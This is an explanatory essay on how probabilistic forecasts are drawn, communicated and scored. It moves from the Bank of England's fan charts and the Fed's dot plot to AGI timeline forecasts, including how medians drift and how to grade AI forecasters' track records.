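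Britton, Fisher and Whitley, who worked at the Bank, explain in *The Inflation Report projections* why it gave this chart up. Readers focused on the central line, which looked precise, and gave more attention to small changes in it than to the risks around it. Bank staff spent at least as much time discussing how the line might be wrong as fine-tuning it. Many readers also took the edges of the band for upper and lower limits on inflation, although the Bank expected inflation to fall outside them about four times in ten. People misread the edges of hurricane cones in the same way.

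### How the Bank built a fan

The Monetary Policy Committee, which has set British interest rates since 1997, made three judgements for each forecast, beginning with the assumptions about the economy that it thought most likely. An economic model turned these assumptions into a path for inflation, which gave the mode, or most likely value, at each date. Britton and colleagues acknowledge that inflation had only a small chance of matching this path.

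The MPC then decided how uncertain the forecast was. It started from the forecast errors of the previous ten years, then widened the fan if it thought the future would be less predictable than that period, or narrowed it if it thought the future would be more predictable.

Last, the MPC judged the skew, which is whether inflation was more likely to miss the central path on one side than on the other. In 1997, for example, several building societies (savings institutions owned by their members) became banks and gave their members windfalls. The Bank thought members would most likely spend only a small part of this money in the first year, but that spending was much more likely to exceed this estimate than fall short of it. To measure such a risk, the MPC simulated the alternative and gave it a probability. If heavier spending had, say, a 30% chance and would add 1 percentage point to inflation,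 it would raise the forecast's mean by 0.3 points and leave its mode, the most likely path, unchanged. The MPC added up these effects to get the gap between the mean and the mode.

An ordinary bell curve has no such gap, so the Bank used a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another at a shared peak. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to a book by the German psychologist Gustav Fechner that appeared in 1897, ten years after his death. If μ is the mode, σ₁ the spread below it and σ₂ the spread above it, the density is:

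- f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₁²) below the mode
- f(x) = A × exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ₂²) above the mode
- A = √(2/π) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

The constant A makes the whole area equal 1 and gives both halves the same height at the mode. Two halves of equal height have areas in proportion to their widths, so

P(below mode) = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

The average of the upper half lies √(2/π) × σ₂ above the mode, and the average of the lower half lies √(2/π) × σ₁ below it. Weighting each half by its share of the probability gives

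mean = mode + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁).

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with σ₁ = 1 below that mode and σ₂ = 2 above it. One third of the probability then lies below the mode. Reaching the median takes another sixth, which is a quarter of the probability above the mode. Half of a bell curve has a quarter of its area within 0.32 standard deviations of the peak, so the median is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 percentage points above the mode, at 2.64%. The mean is 0.80 points above the mode, at 2.80%.

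| Summary | Inflation | Chance that inflation is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.00% | 33% |
| Median | 2.64% | 50% |
| Mean | 2.80% | 54% |

A newspaper could report that the Bank forecasts 2% inflation when the Bank thinks there is a two-in-three chance that inflation will be higher. AI 2027 had the same problem because its title gave the most likely year, which was earlier than its authors' median forecasts.

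The example is more lopsided than real forecasts were. According to Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, the Bank's November 2022 projection, which assumed its interest rate would stay at 3%, had a most likely inflation rate of 0.84% and a mean of 1.34%. Deputy Governor Dave Ramsden called the skew on that month's fan chart "historically large". Even this half-point gap mattered, because inflation was on course to undershoot the Bank's 2% target by about 1.2 points using the most likely rate and 0.7 using the mean.

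### Where the dark band goes

The Bank used the deepest red for the fan's central band, which contained the mode and held 10% of the probability, with equal density at its two edges. It then added lighter bands in pairs, one on each side, with each pair holding another 10%, until the fan covered 90%. The remaining 10% lay in the white space outside the fan.

In the example, the darkest band runs from 1.87% to 2.25%, so it contains neither the median nor the mean. The whole fan runs from 0.36% to 5.29% and covers 90% of the probability, with 3.3% below it and 6.7% above. A reader who knows only that it covers 90% would probably guess that 5% lies on each side.

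*Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart* (Wallis, 1999) proposed shading between percentiles instead. The darkest band would then run from the 45th percentile to the 55th, which in the example is 2.44% to 2.84%. This band doesn't overlap the Bank's, although both come from the same forecast. Wallis also argued that the Bank's choices made sense only under an "all-or-nothing" view of errors. The mode is the best single guess when every miss is equally bad, whether by a tenth of a point or by five points. That assumption is unrealistic for inflation, and it would be just as unrealistic for AGI, where being wrong by twenty years is usually much worse than being wrong by one.

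A reader who disliked the shading could redraw it. The Bank published the mode, a measure of spread, and the difference between mean and mode, as *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes, and those three numbers fix the entire curve. (The measure of spread isn't the standard deviation, so anyone redoing the arithmetic has to convert it first.)

### How good the forecasts were

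If the fans were well calibrated, inflation should have fallen in the darkest band about one time in ten and somewhere in the fan about nine times in ten. The Bank checked this in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005), but warned that with so few charts it was hard to tell skill from luck. It couldn't yet test any two-year forecast of consumer price inflation, because the MPC had begun forecasting that measure only in February 2004.

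The sample was effectively even smaller because the forecasts overlapped. The MPC published a forecast every quarter, but two-year forecasts made in successive quarters share seven quarters, and one jump in oil prices can throw off all the forecasts that cover it. The eight years from mid-1997 to mid-2005 contain only four two-year periods that don't overlap.

Opinion on the width of the fans changed with events. Kate Barker, who sat on the MPC from 2001 to 2010, recalls in *The Bernanke Review* (a collection of responses to Bernanke's review, edited by Aikman and Barwell) that Wallis criticised the charts of the early 2000s for being too wide. During the financial crisis, the economy then moved in ways that the charts had shown as fairly improbable. Barker took part in a decision to widen the fans during the crisis, and says that while she was on the committee it never seemed appropriate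 to announce that uncertainty had fallen. She also thinks the method was weak because little thought went into how the shocks of the past ten years might relate to the next ones.

People could reasonably have called the same fan charts too wide in 2005 and too narrow in 2009. Even a decade of quarterly results can give the wrong impression if nothing dramatic happens during that time.

The inflation of the early 2020s produced much larger errors. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) nevertheless found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate compared with common benchmarks, and Bernanke found little basis for singling out the Bank from other central banks. Both findings compare the accuracy of the Bank's forecasts with that of other forecasts, so they do not show that the bands were the right width.

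### Who looked at the fans

The Bank had hoped the charts would draw attention away from the central path, but Bernanke concluded that the public took little notice of them and that the media rarely showed them.

The economists who responded to him in Aikman and Barwell's collection mostly accept this but disagree about why. Charles Goodhart, another former member of the MPC, blames the audience. He thinks the public, politicians and the media want to know what will happen and care less about the risks, and that if they rely on the central forecast and it turns out wrong, they can blame the Bank. Barker reports that people in financial markets paid a lot of attention to the mode and the mean and understood both, including what the skew meant. She is less sure that they learned much from changes in the fan's width. She adds that a very wide fan could make less informed readers think the Bank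 didn't know what it was doing.

Goodhart says that while Mark Carney was governor, the Bank kept the two-year inflation fan at a constant width with no skew. Readers who had seen one such fan could therefore learn nothing new from the next except the position of its centre.

These are insiders' recollections, and the collection includes no experiment on readers. The insiders agree that people still took a single path from the 1990s fan chart, even though only a dark band marked the central path. This matters for communicating AGI forecasts.

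### Bernanke's review and the replies

The Bank asked Bernanke in July 2023 to review its forecasting, and published his report on 12 April 2024 with 12 recommendations. The eleventh was to drop the fan charts and stop publishing mean forecasts. He thought the charts had "weak conceptual foundations" and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, according to Climate Econometrics' *The Bernanke Review Overview and Data*. He found that adjustments to their width and skew had little or no explicit basis in data, and called the charts' construction "uncomfortably ad hoc".

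He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast and to describe other risks in words. David Aikman, a former Bank economist, points out that these scenarios are more like sensitivity tests than stories, since each would show how the forecast changes when the Bank alters an important assumption.

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis* reported that the Bank would phase in the main reforms.

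Several of the economists in Aikman and Barwell's collection thought the charts needed repair more than replacement. Richard Barwell argues that the MPC should set interest rates by the probability-weighted mean of all possible outcomes, and that this mean can't be worked out from scenarios. If the Bank says only that risks point upwards, people will know that the mean is above the mode but not by how much. He would have put more effort into estimating the mean and the fan properly.

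Goodhart replies that so many scenarios are possible that choosing a few is even more ad hoc than drawing a fan. He also expects readers to ignore the scenarios and go straight to the middle path, as they did before.

Aikman's objection concerns accountability. Over a long enough period, outsiders could check whether inflation fell inside each band as often as the Bank had said it would. He doesn't see how they could do this with scenarios that have no probabilities. This seems to me the most serious drawback of Bernanke's proposal, because forecasters can't build up a track record from forecasts that can't be wrong.

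Shamik Dhar, who worked on the Bank's forecasts in the 1990s, combines scenarios with fan charts. At his investment firm, he writes several scenarios, gives each a probability and its own bell curve, adds the curves together, and draws the result as a fan chart. In an invented example, one scenario has a 60% chance and puts inflation around 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The other has a 40% chance and puts it around 4%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The combined distribution has a mean of 2.8% and a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, wider than either scenario's because their centres are far apart. An AGI forecaster could do the same with a fast scenario and a slow one, giving readers both the stories and their probabilities.

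### Sweden's fans and the Federal Reserve's dots

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, also began publishing probability forecasts of inflation in the late 1990s, using the same two-piece distribution. *Fan Charts as Useful 'Maps' for an Inflation-Targeting Central Bank* (Virmani, 2004) uses the Riksbank's method to show how a central bank can systematically add its own judgements to a statistical model's forecast. A fan chart can therefore include judgement without being arbitrary, provided the bank records what it changed and why.

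Unlike a fan chart, the US Federal Reserve's dot plot shows how much policymakers disagree but not how uncertain each one is. Four times a year, each policymaker projects the path of interest rates, and the Fed plots the projections as anonymous dots. The dots look like those in a quantile dotplot, but each one represents a person rather than an equally likely outcome. If all 19 policymakers projected a rate of 4%, the dots would form a single stack even if everyone was very unsure. A chart of AI experts' median years for AGI would also leave out each expert's uncertainty.

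In March 2026, no Fed official projected a rate increase that year. By June, with conflict in Iran pushing up inflation, nine of the 18 who submitted projections did, according to Mint's *Five takeaways from Kevin Warsh’s first meeting as Fed chairman*. By late October the Fed had raised rates. Anyone who had read the March dots as a probability distribution would have put the chance of an increase at zero. Some officials may well have thought in March that an increase was possible, but they had no way to show that in the dots.

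In *Improving Fed communications* (2025), Bernanke also criticised the Fed for putting too much emphasis on the most likely outlook, and proposed that it publish a quarterly economic review alongside the policymakers' projections.

The dot plot may not last. Kevin Warsh, who became the Fed's chair in 2026, left out his own dot in June and launched a review of the Fed's communications (Saphir, 2026, *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*). He dislikes giving markets advance guidance about interest rates. In late October, Richter (2026) wrote in *Fed Holds Rates, but with 2 Dissenters* that it was unclear whether the dots would survive into 2027, and that December's could be the last.

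One argument against publishing projected interest rates is that people treat them as promises. The economist Adrian Pagan, writing in Aikman and Barwell's collection, says this happened in Australia, where people made decisions assuming the suggested path would come true. Chris Giles of the Financial Times answers that central banks that publish such paths have had no severe problems. When the head of an AI company forecasts AGI, listeners may similarly not know whether the date is a prediction or a plan.

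### From inflation to the date of AGI

A fan chart shows a probability distribution for a quantity, such as inflation, at each future date, while an AGI forecast shows a probability distribution for the date AGI arrives. A forecaster can convert between the two if she can name a measure of AI progress and the level at which AGI would arrive.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when an index of AI capability has risen by 50 points. She expects the index to rise at a steady rate but doesn't know how fast. Her estimate of the rate is a bell curve centred on 10 points a year, with a standard deviation of 4. A fan chart of her forecast for the index is symmetrical. After five years, its 80% band runs from 24 to 76 points above today's level, with 50 in the middle.

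She then draws a horizontal line at 50 points. At each date, the share of the fan above the line is the probability that AGI has arrived, which is 5% after three years, 50% after five and 89% after ten. The top of the 80% band crosses the line after 3.3 years and the bottom after 10.3, so the 10th percentile is less than two years before the median and the 90th is more than five years after it. The forecast of the date is lopsided, even though the forecast of the pace is symmetrical, because the time needed is 50 divided by the rate. Progress at 15 points a year instead of 10 brings the date forward by 1.7 years, while progress at 5 points a year delays it by five.

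If forecasters published a fan chart as well as dates, they could check their forecasts every quarter. An AGI date can be checked only once, and one result can't show whether a forecaster was well calibrated or lucky. The LEAP panel's forecast of software task length for the end of 2026 allowed this kind of interim check.

Such checks have limits. If the whole forecast depends on one unknown rate, ten quarterly results are far from ten independent tests. The Bank's overlapping forecasts were not independent either. The forecaster could also predict the index perfectly and still be wrong that 50 points is enough for AGI.

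An AGI forecaster would find it harder than the Bank of England to choose how wide to make the distribution. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) could start from ten years of its own forecast errors, and Bernanke still found its adjustments ad hoc. Nobody has a record of past errors in dating AGI, so the width of an AGI forecast is mostly judgement. The forecaster can still write down where each part of the width came from, as the MPC did with its risks.

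The width of a central bank's fan chart also depends on the assumptions behind it. The Bank of England's early fan charts assumed that interest rates would stay unchanged. Goodhart notes that the Bank would respond if inflation strayed far from its target, so these charts were too wide as forecasts of what would actually happen. An AGI forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown also leaves out a response. This probably makes the forecast too early, because alarming progress would lead governments to intervene.

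Goodhart once considered having a central bank publish an even number of scenarios, with none in the middle, to stop people from fixing on the central path. He thought the "howl of rage" would make this politically impossible. An AGI forecaster could do it, but her readers would probably still take the middle of the range as her best estimate.

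## What it means when the median year passes

Most people who remember an AGI forecast remember one year from it, often the median, and judge the forecaster when that year comes. Even if she is well calibrated, about half of the events she forecasts will not have happened by their median year. A missed median is no more surprising than a coin landing tails, although the public rarely treats it that way.

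### The forecast after a miss

The invented forecaster from the first section had a median of 5 years and a σ of 1. Suppose five years pass without AGI. The half of her probability that lay in those years is gone, and the other half now has to add up to 100%. If F(t) is the probability she first gave to arrival by year t, and s years have passed without AGI, her new probability of arrival by year t is

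(F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

Since F(5) is 0.5, five years without AGI are enough to move her median to her old 75th percentile, where F(t) is 0.75. That is 5 × exp(0.674) ≈ 9.8 years after the original forecast. Her new 80% interval runs from her old 55th percentile to her old 95th, or from 5.7 to 25.9 years.

| Years passed without AGI | New median, in years from the original forecast | Median wait from now |
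|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 years |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 9.8 | 4.8 years |
| 10 | 16.0 | 6.0 years |

If an interviewer asked the forecaster every year how far away AGI was, she would answer "four or five years" each time for the first five years. These answers all follow from her original forecast, though they sound evasive. Meanwhile, her estimate of the chance that AGI will arrive within the next twelve months rises from 5% when she first published to 14% at the end of year 5.

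The median of a real forecast can move further. Forethought divides Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. If the 13% is spread evenly over its four years, his cumulative probability reaches 75% in late 2036. If 2030, his median year, ended without AI that matched top experts, and he had learned nothing else, his median would therefore move by about six years. A newspaper would probably report this as a six-year delay, even though his original forecast already implied the change.

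In practice, a forecaster also learns from five years of watching AI develop. Her new median could be well before year 9.8 if progress has been fast, or well after it if progress has stalled.

### How much one miss counts against a forecaster

A missed median is limited evidence against the forecaster who gave it. Suppose one forecaster's median for AGI was five years away, while a rival was certain that AGI would not arrive within those five years. If it doesn't arrive, the rival gave a 100% chance to what happened and the forecaster gave it 50%, so a reader should double the odds that the rival has the better forecast. A reader who trusted them equally before should now think there is a two-thirds chance that the rival's forecast is better. A missed median can't more than double the odds in any rival's favor, because nobody can give an event more than a 100% chance.

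Passing the 90th-percentile year without AGI can count five times as much against a forecast as passing the median year, because the forecaster gave such a long wait only a 10% chance, compared with 50% for the median. For the hypothetical forecaster, the 90th-percentile year is 18 years away, so the passage of time alone won't provide strong evidence against the forecast until then.

Several missed medians are also stronger evidence of poor calibration when the questions are unrelated. On ten such questions, a calibrated forecaster has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of every event coming later than the median. But if ten people all give 2030 as their median for AGI and the year passes without it, their misses all concern the same event and count as one surprise.

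### Scoring a whole distribution

The best-known rule for scoring probability forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster whose median for AGI is 2031 gives it a 50% chance of arriving by then, and her score on that forecast will be 0.25 whether or not it does.

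The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Suppose she thinks an event has a 30% chance. If she says 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. It worsens to 0.25 if she exaggerates to 50%, and to 0.30 if she rounds down to 0%.

A scorer can grade a distribution over dates by asking the same question about several deadlines and averaging the scores. The table gives average Brier scores for the invented forecaster and for the second forecaster from the section on likelihood words, whose median was 8 years and whose curve was much narrower (σ = 0.2). Both made their forecasts at the end of 2026, and the four deadlines are the ends of 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2044.

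| AGI arrives in | Wide forecast | Narrow forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 2033 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The narrow forecast scores much better than the wide one if AGI arrives close to its median and much worse if AGI comes early. The wide forecast gets a middling score in both cases, so it scores worse than a more confident forecast that turns out to be right. If the forecasts are scored at every possible deadline instead of just four, this method becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which statisticians use for forecasts of quantities and dates.

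The Brier score penalizes forecasters who are nearly certain and wrong only a little more than those who are fairly confident and wrong. The wide forecaster gave a 10% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2044, and the narrow one gave about 1 in 40,000. If it hasn't arrived by then, their Brier scores for that deadline will be 0.81 and 1.00. The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Their logarithmic scores would be 2.3 and 10.6. A scorer who thinks false certainty about AGI is especially dangerous should prefer the logarithmic score.

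### The wrong side of maybe

If a meteorologist gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, many people conclude that she was wrong because her number was above 50%. In *Superforecasting* (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner call this the "wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy". They think it pushes forecasters towards phrases such as "a fair chance", which they can stretch to fit either outcome.

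Just before the 2016 American presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump about a 29% chance of winning, the New York Times about 15% and the Huffington Post about 2%. After he won, many commentators said that the forecasters as a group had failed. All three did score worse on that question than a 50% forecast would have (Brier scores of 0.50, 0.72 and 0.96, against 0.25, where lower is better). But FiveThirtyEight had given Trump's victory about fifteen times the probability that the Huffington Post had, and a reader who dismissed both forecasts ignored the best evidence the election provided about which to trust.

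Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, tested whether a forecaster's choice of words or numbers affects how much credibility she loses. They told 291 people about a volcanologist who gave a low chance of a lava flow extending 3.5 km, expressed as "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or both, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness on five-point scales, and again after learning that the lava had gone beyond 3.5 km.

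The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, most with the word alone and least with the number alone. The format explained about 8% of the variation in lost credibility and about 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the prediction had been. Writing "unlikely (20% likelihood)" protected the volcanologist much less than the number alone. Putting the number first helped, since people thought "20% likelihood (unlikely)" was significantly more correct than "unlikely".

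In a second experiment, 243 people read about a flood or a forest fire. An expert who had given a range of 10–30% kept as much credibility as one who had said 20%, and both kept more than one who had said "unlikely". A third experiment with 246 people added a narrower range, 15–25%, and found no significant difference between the three numerical versions. A forecaster can therefore admit that her probability is uncertain without losing more credibility if she misses. The format had no overall effect on whether people would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance, so the credibility ratings may be a poor guide to whose warnings people would follow.

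Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening, so the event seems to contradict the forecast if it occurs. If they are right, "unlikely" should fare better than a numerical probability when the event doesn't happen.

*Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, a 2017 paper by the same three researchers, also covered "likely" events that failed to happen, and found that using numbers helped preserve credibility only when the stated probability was low. This limits how useful the experiments are to people who forecast an early AGI. A forecaster who calls AGI "unlikely" by 2028 would probably have been better off writing "20%" if it arrives in 2027. But there is no evidence that a number would protect the credibility of someone who writes "likely by 2030" if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Jenkins and colleagues didn't test a 50% chance,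 which is what a median expresses.

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord writes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but that most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects some complaints in 2027, because many people have heard of the AI 2027 scenario and many news outlets reported it as a sharp prediction. He also fears that people will dismiss the wider community as well as those who named the year. He thinks that if AI hasn't transformed the world by 2035, people who work on its catastrophic risks may have lost much of their influence because their warnings seem discredited.

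Some critics have passed judgment before 2027. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who calls the "doomer" community's predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock mainly complains that these people misjudged politics and says little about their dates, but his verdict covers the whole community, as Ord feared.

AI 2027's forecast has changed since Ord wrote, and is now that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If "probably" means 60%, a miss could count against the forecast by a factor of up to 2.5. That would still be far from a refutation, but critics would have a better case than they had against the original scenario.

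### Can a wide forecast be wrong?

Giving a probability distribution protects forecasters from unfair criticism when the median year passes, but it can also protect them from fair criticism. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He gave some chance to its arriving next year and some to its still not having arrived in 2130, so neither outcome would prove him wrong. By 2130, few if any of the people who heard the forecast will be alive to judge it.

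A forecaster with a wide distribution can tell governments that AI may transform the world within five years and ask them to act at once. If it hasn't happened after five years, she can truthfully say that she always thought a later date more likely, then repeat the warning with a new date. Governments have to take on the burden of acting long before anyone can check whether she was right. Others can use a scoring rule to grade her on each deadline as it passes, but all of those deadlines concern one event. Because a missed median does little damage to a wide forecast, a forecaster who cares about her reputation has a reason to publish a wider distribution than the one she believes.

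A wide forecast can still accurately reflect a forecaster's uncertainty, and if she narrowed it to make it easier to refute, she would be claiming knowledge she doesn't have. But the critics are right that predictions of an arrival date can't be checked soon enough to hold forecasters to account. Forecasters can answer them only by making predictions that resolve much sooner.

In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives an 85% chance that an AI would score over 90% on the programming test SWE-Bench Verified by the end of August 2026. This forecast can be scored because it has a threshold, a deadline and a probability. It would earn a Brier score of 0.02 if it came true and 0.72 if it didn't.

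A prediction about whether AI will pass a particular test by a given date can be a better check on a forecaster's view than her median year. Suppose she is evenly divided between a theory in which AGI comes soon and one in which it takes decades. AI has an 80% chance of passing the test by the end of 2028 under the first theory and a 20% chance under the second. If AI fails, the odds shift by a factor of four, and her probability for the first theory falls from 50% to 20%. A missed median can shift the odds by a factor of two at most. The test is this informative only if AI's chance of passing differs greatly between the two theories.

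### Three attempts to grade AI forecasts

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of their scenario with what happened. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% in a preliminary update. They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

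The average combines predictions with very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June as predicted. The length of programming tasks that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model that matched the scenario's speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the faulty graph they posted when they launched the scenario. The average also depends on the method used. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%, though they consider this a worse measure.

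The two authors graded their own predictions, but they published each prediction and result in a spreadsheet for others to check. Their grade measures how closely events followed the scenario, not how accurate the probabilities behind it were. Scott Alexander had described AI 2027 as a scenario with about a 1 in 5 chance of events moving that fast, so its authors should have expected roughly 65% or 75% of its pace. A grade given partway through the scenario can also change quickly. Nine months later, the group estimated from METR's figures that AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

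A survey by the AI Digest came closer to testing probabilities. It asked 421 people, many of them early in careers in AI, to forecast several measures for the end of 2025, and some also gave 80% intervals. Epoch AI compared the answers with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
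| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 intervals contained the actual result, close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters. That is encouraging, but the intervals covered only seven results, and people who chose to give an interval may have taken more care than those who didn't. The forecasters did much worse on revenue, where nearly fivefold growth in a year surprised even people who expected fast progress.

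The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category, which is a common hazard for short-term predictions. The makers of OSWorld also changed most of its tasks in the middle of the year, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

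In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had been too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

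Todd included his own mistakes. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 underestimated revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year.

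The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. The median alone doesn't show how badly the researchers did, because that depends on the probability they gave to the two years after the survey. Todd's forecast is easier to score because he gave such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, his Brier score is 0.86.

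These errors bear on the worry that wide forecasts protect alarmists, because the people who most needed that protection over this period had expected too little progress. Moving every AI forecast earlier to correct for this would still be risky, because the direction of the errors has changed before. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions that found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting faster progress than occurred. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checked 32 milestones from AI Impacts' 2016 survey after the release of ChatGPT, judged the experts' forecasts "just right" overall.

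It is also unclear how much accuracy on short-term questions carries over to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the tests measure much less of what AGI requires. Naam points out that the tests favour clear-cut tasks, because researchers need tasks a computer can mark right or wrong, and that real work is messier. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but asks where the economic growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that large effects on employment and GDP haven't appeared, and says he and most other forecasters expected that.

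A forecaster who wants her short-term record to support her AGI date should include forecasts that people with early and late AGI dates would disagree about. She could forecast what share of an AI company's own research tasks AI will complete without help by the end of 2027, or how much employment in a particular occupation will have fallen by 2028. These outcomes are harder to measure than test scores, but her critics would learn much more from them.

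## How to report that a forecast has moved

An AGI forecast can change many times before its median year, because time has passed without AGI, because the forecaster has learned something about AI, or because she has changed her definition, her model or the summary statistic she reports. A newspaper can report any of these changes as "AGI delayed by two years", but readers learn something new about AI only when new evidence caused the change.

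### How a median drifts

The invented forecaster's median starts to move later long before her median year arrives. Suppose she gave AGI a 16% chance of arriving within the first 1.8 years, and it doesn't. Her median then moves from year 5 to year 6.1, although she has learned only that AGI isn't here yet.

Her probability of arrival by a fixed date behaves differently. She began with a 76% chance of AGI by year 10. If nothing has happened after 1.8 years, this falls to 71%. But AGI also had a 16% chance of arriving during those 1.8 years, and then the probability would have risen to 100%. The average of the two results is

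0.16 × 100% + 0.84 × 71% ≈ 76%,

which is where she started. The same is true of any fixed date and any kind of evidence, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should raise it now. Medians don't work this way. Even if AGI's actual arrival date replaces her median in the cases where it comes early, the average after 1.8 years is 5.3 years, not 5.

Without other news, the probability of AGI by a fixed date will also fall as time passes and AGI doesn't arrive. But unlike the median date, it doesn't magnify small changes of mind. The LEAP panel's overall probability of AGI rises from about 40% by 2050 to 60% by 2065, or 1.3 percentage points a year. If the panel became 5 points less confident about every date in that period, its median would move almost four years later. A reader would probably find "four years later" much more dramatic than "45% instead of 50%".

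### Two forecasters' medians since 2018

The AI Futures Project has published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's median forecasts up to January 2026, and its later updates extend both series. In the tables, "same" means that the milestone hasn't changed since the row above.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Human-machine intelligence parity |
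| Early 2020 | About 2050 | High-level machine intelligence |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| August 2021 and early 2022 | 2029 | "AI timelines", with no milestone named |
| December 2022 | 2027 | Same |
| November 2023 | 2027 | AI able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Same |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Intelligence explosion |
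| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
| November 2025 | Around 2030 | Same |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | AGI, defined as TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Same |
| August 2026 | By the end of 2028 | SAR |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Same |

| Lifland's forecast | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2041 | "Weakly general AI" on Metaculus |
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI |
| July 2022 | About 2050 | Same |
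| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Same |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Same |
| April 2025 | 2031 | AGI, defined as TED-AI |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Same |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Same |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | Same |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Same |
| Before the November 2026 update | About 2030 | SAR |
| November 2026 | 2027 | Same |

The April 2026 dates are approximate because the group reported only that its TED-AI medians had moved about 1.5 years earlier.

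The group later estimated Kokotajlo's first two medians from the probability he had given to AGI arriving by 2040, which rose from 30% in 2018 to 40% in early 2020. The conversion turned that ten-point rise into a twenty-year drop in his median. His median had dropped another twenty years by November 2020, but he was by then forecasting a different event, the point after which people can no longer change the outcome, so these figures don't show how much of the second drop was a change of mind.

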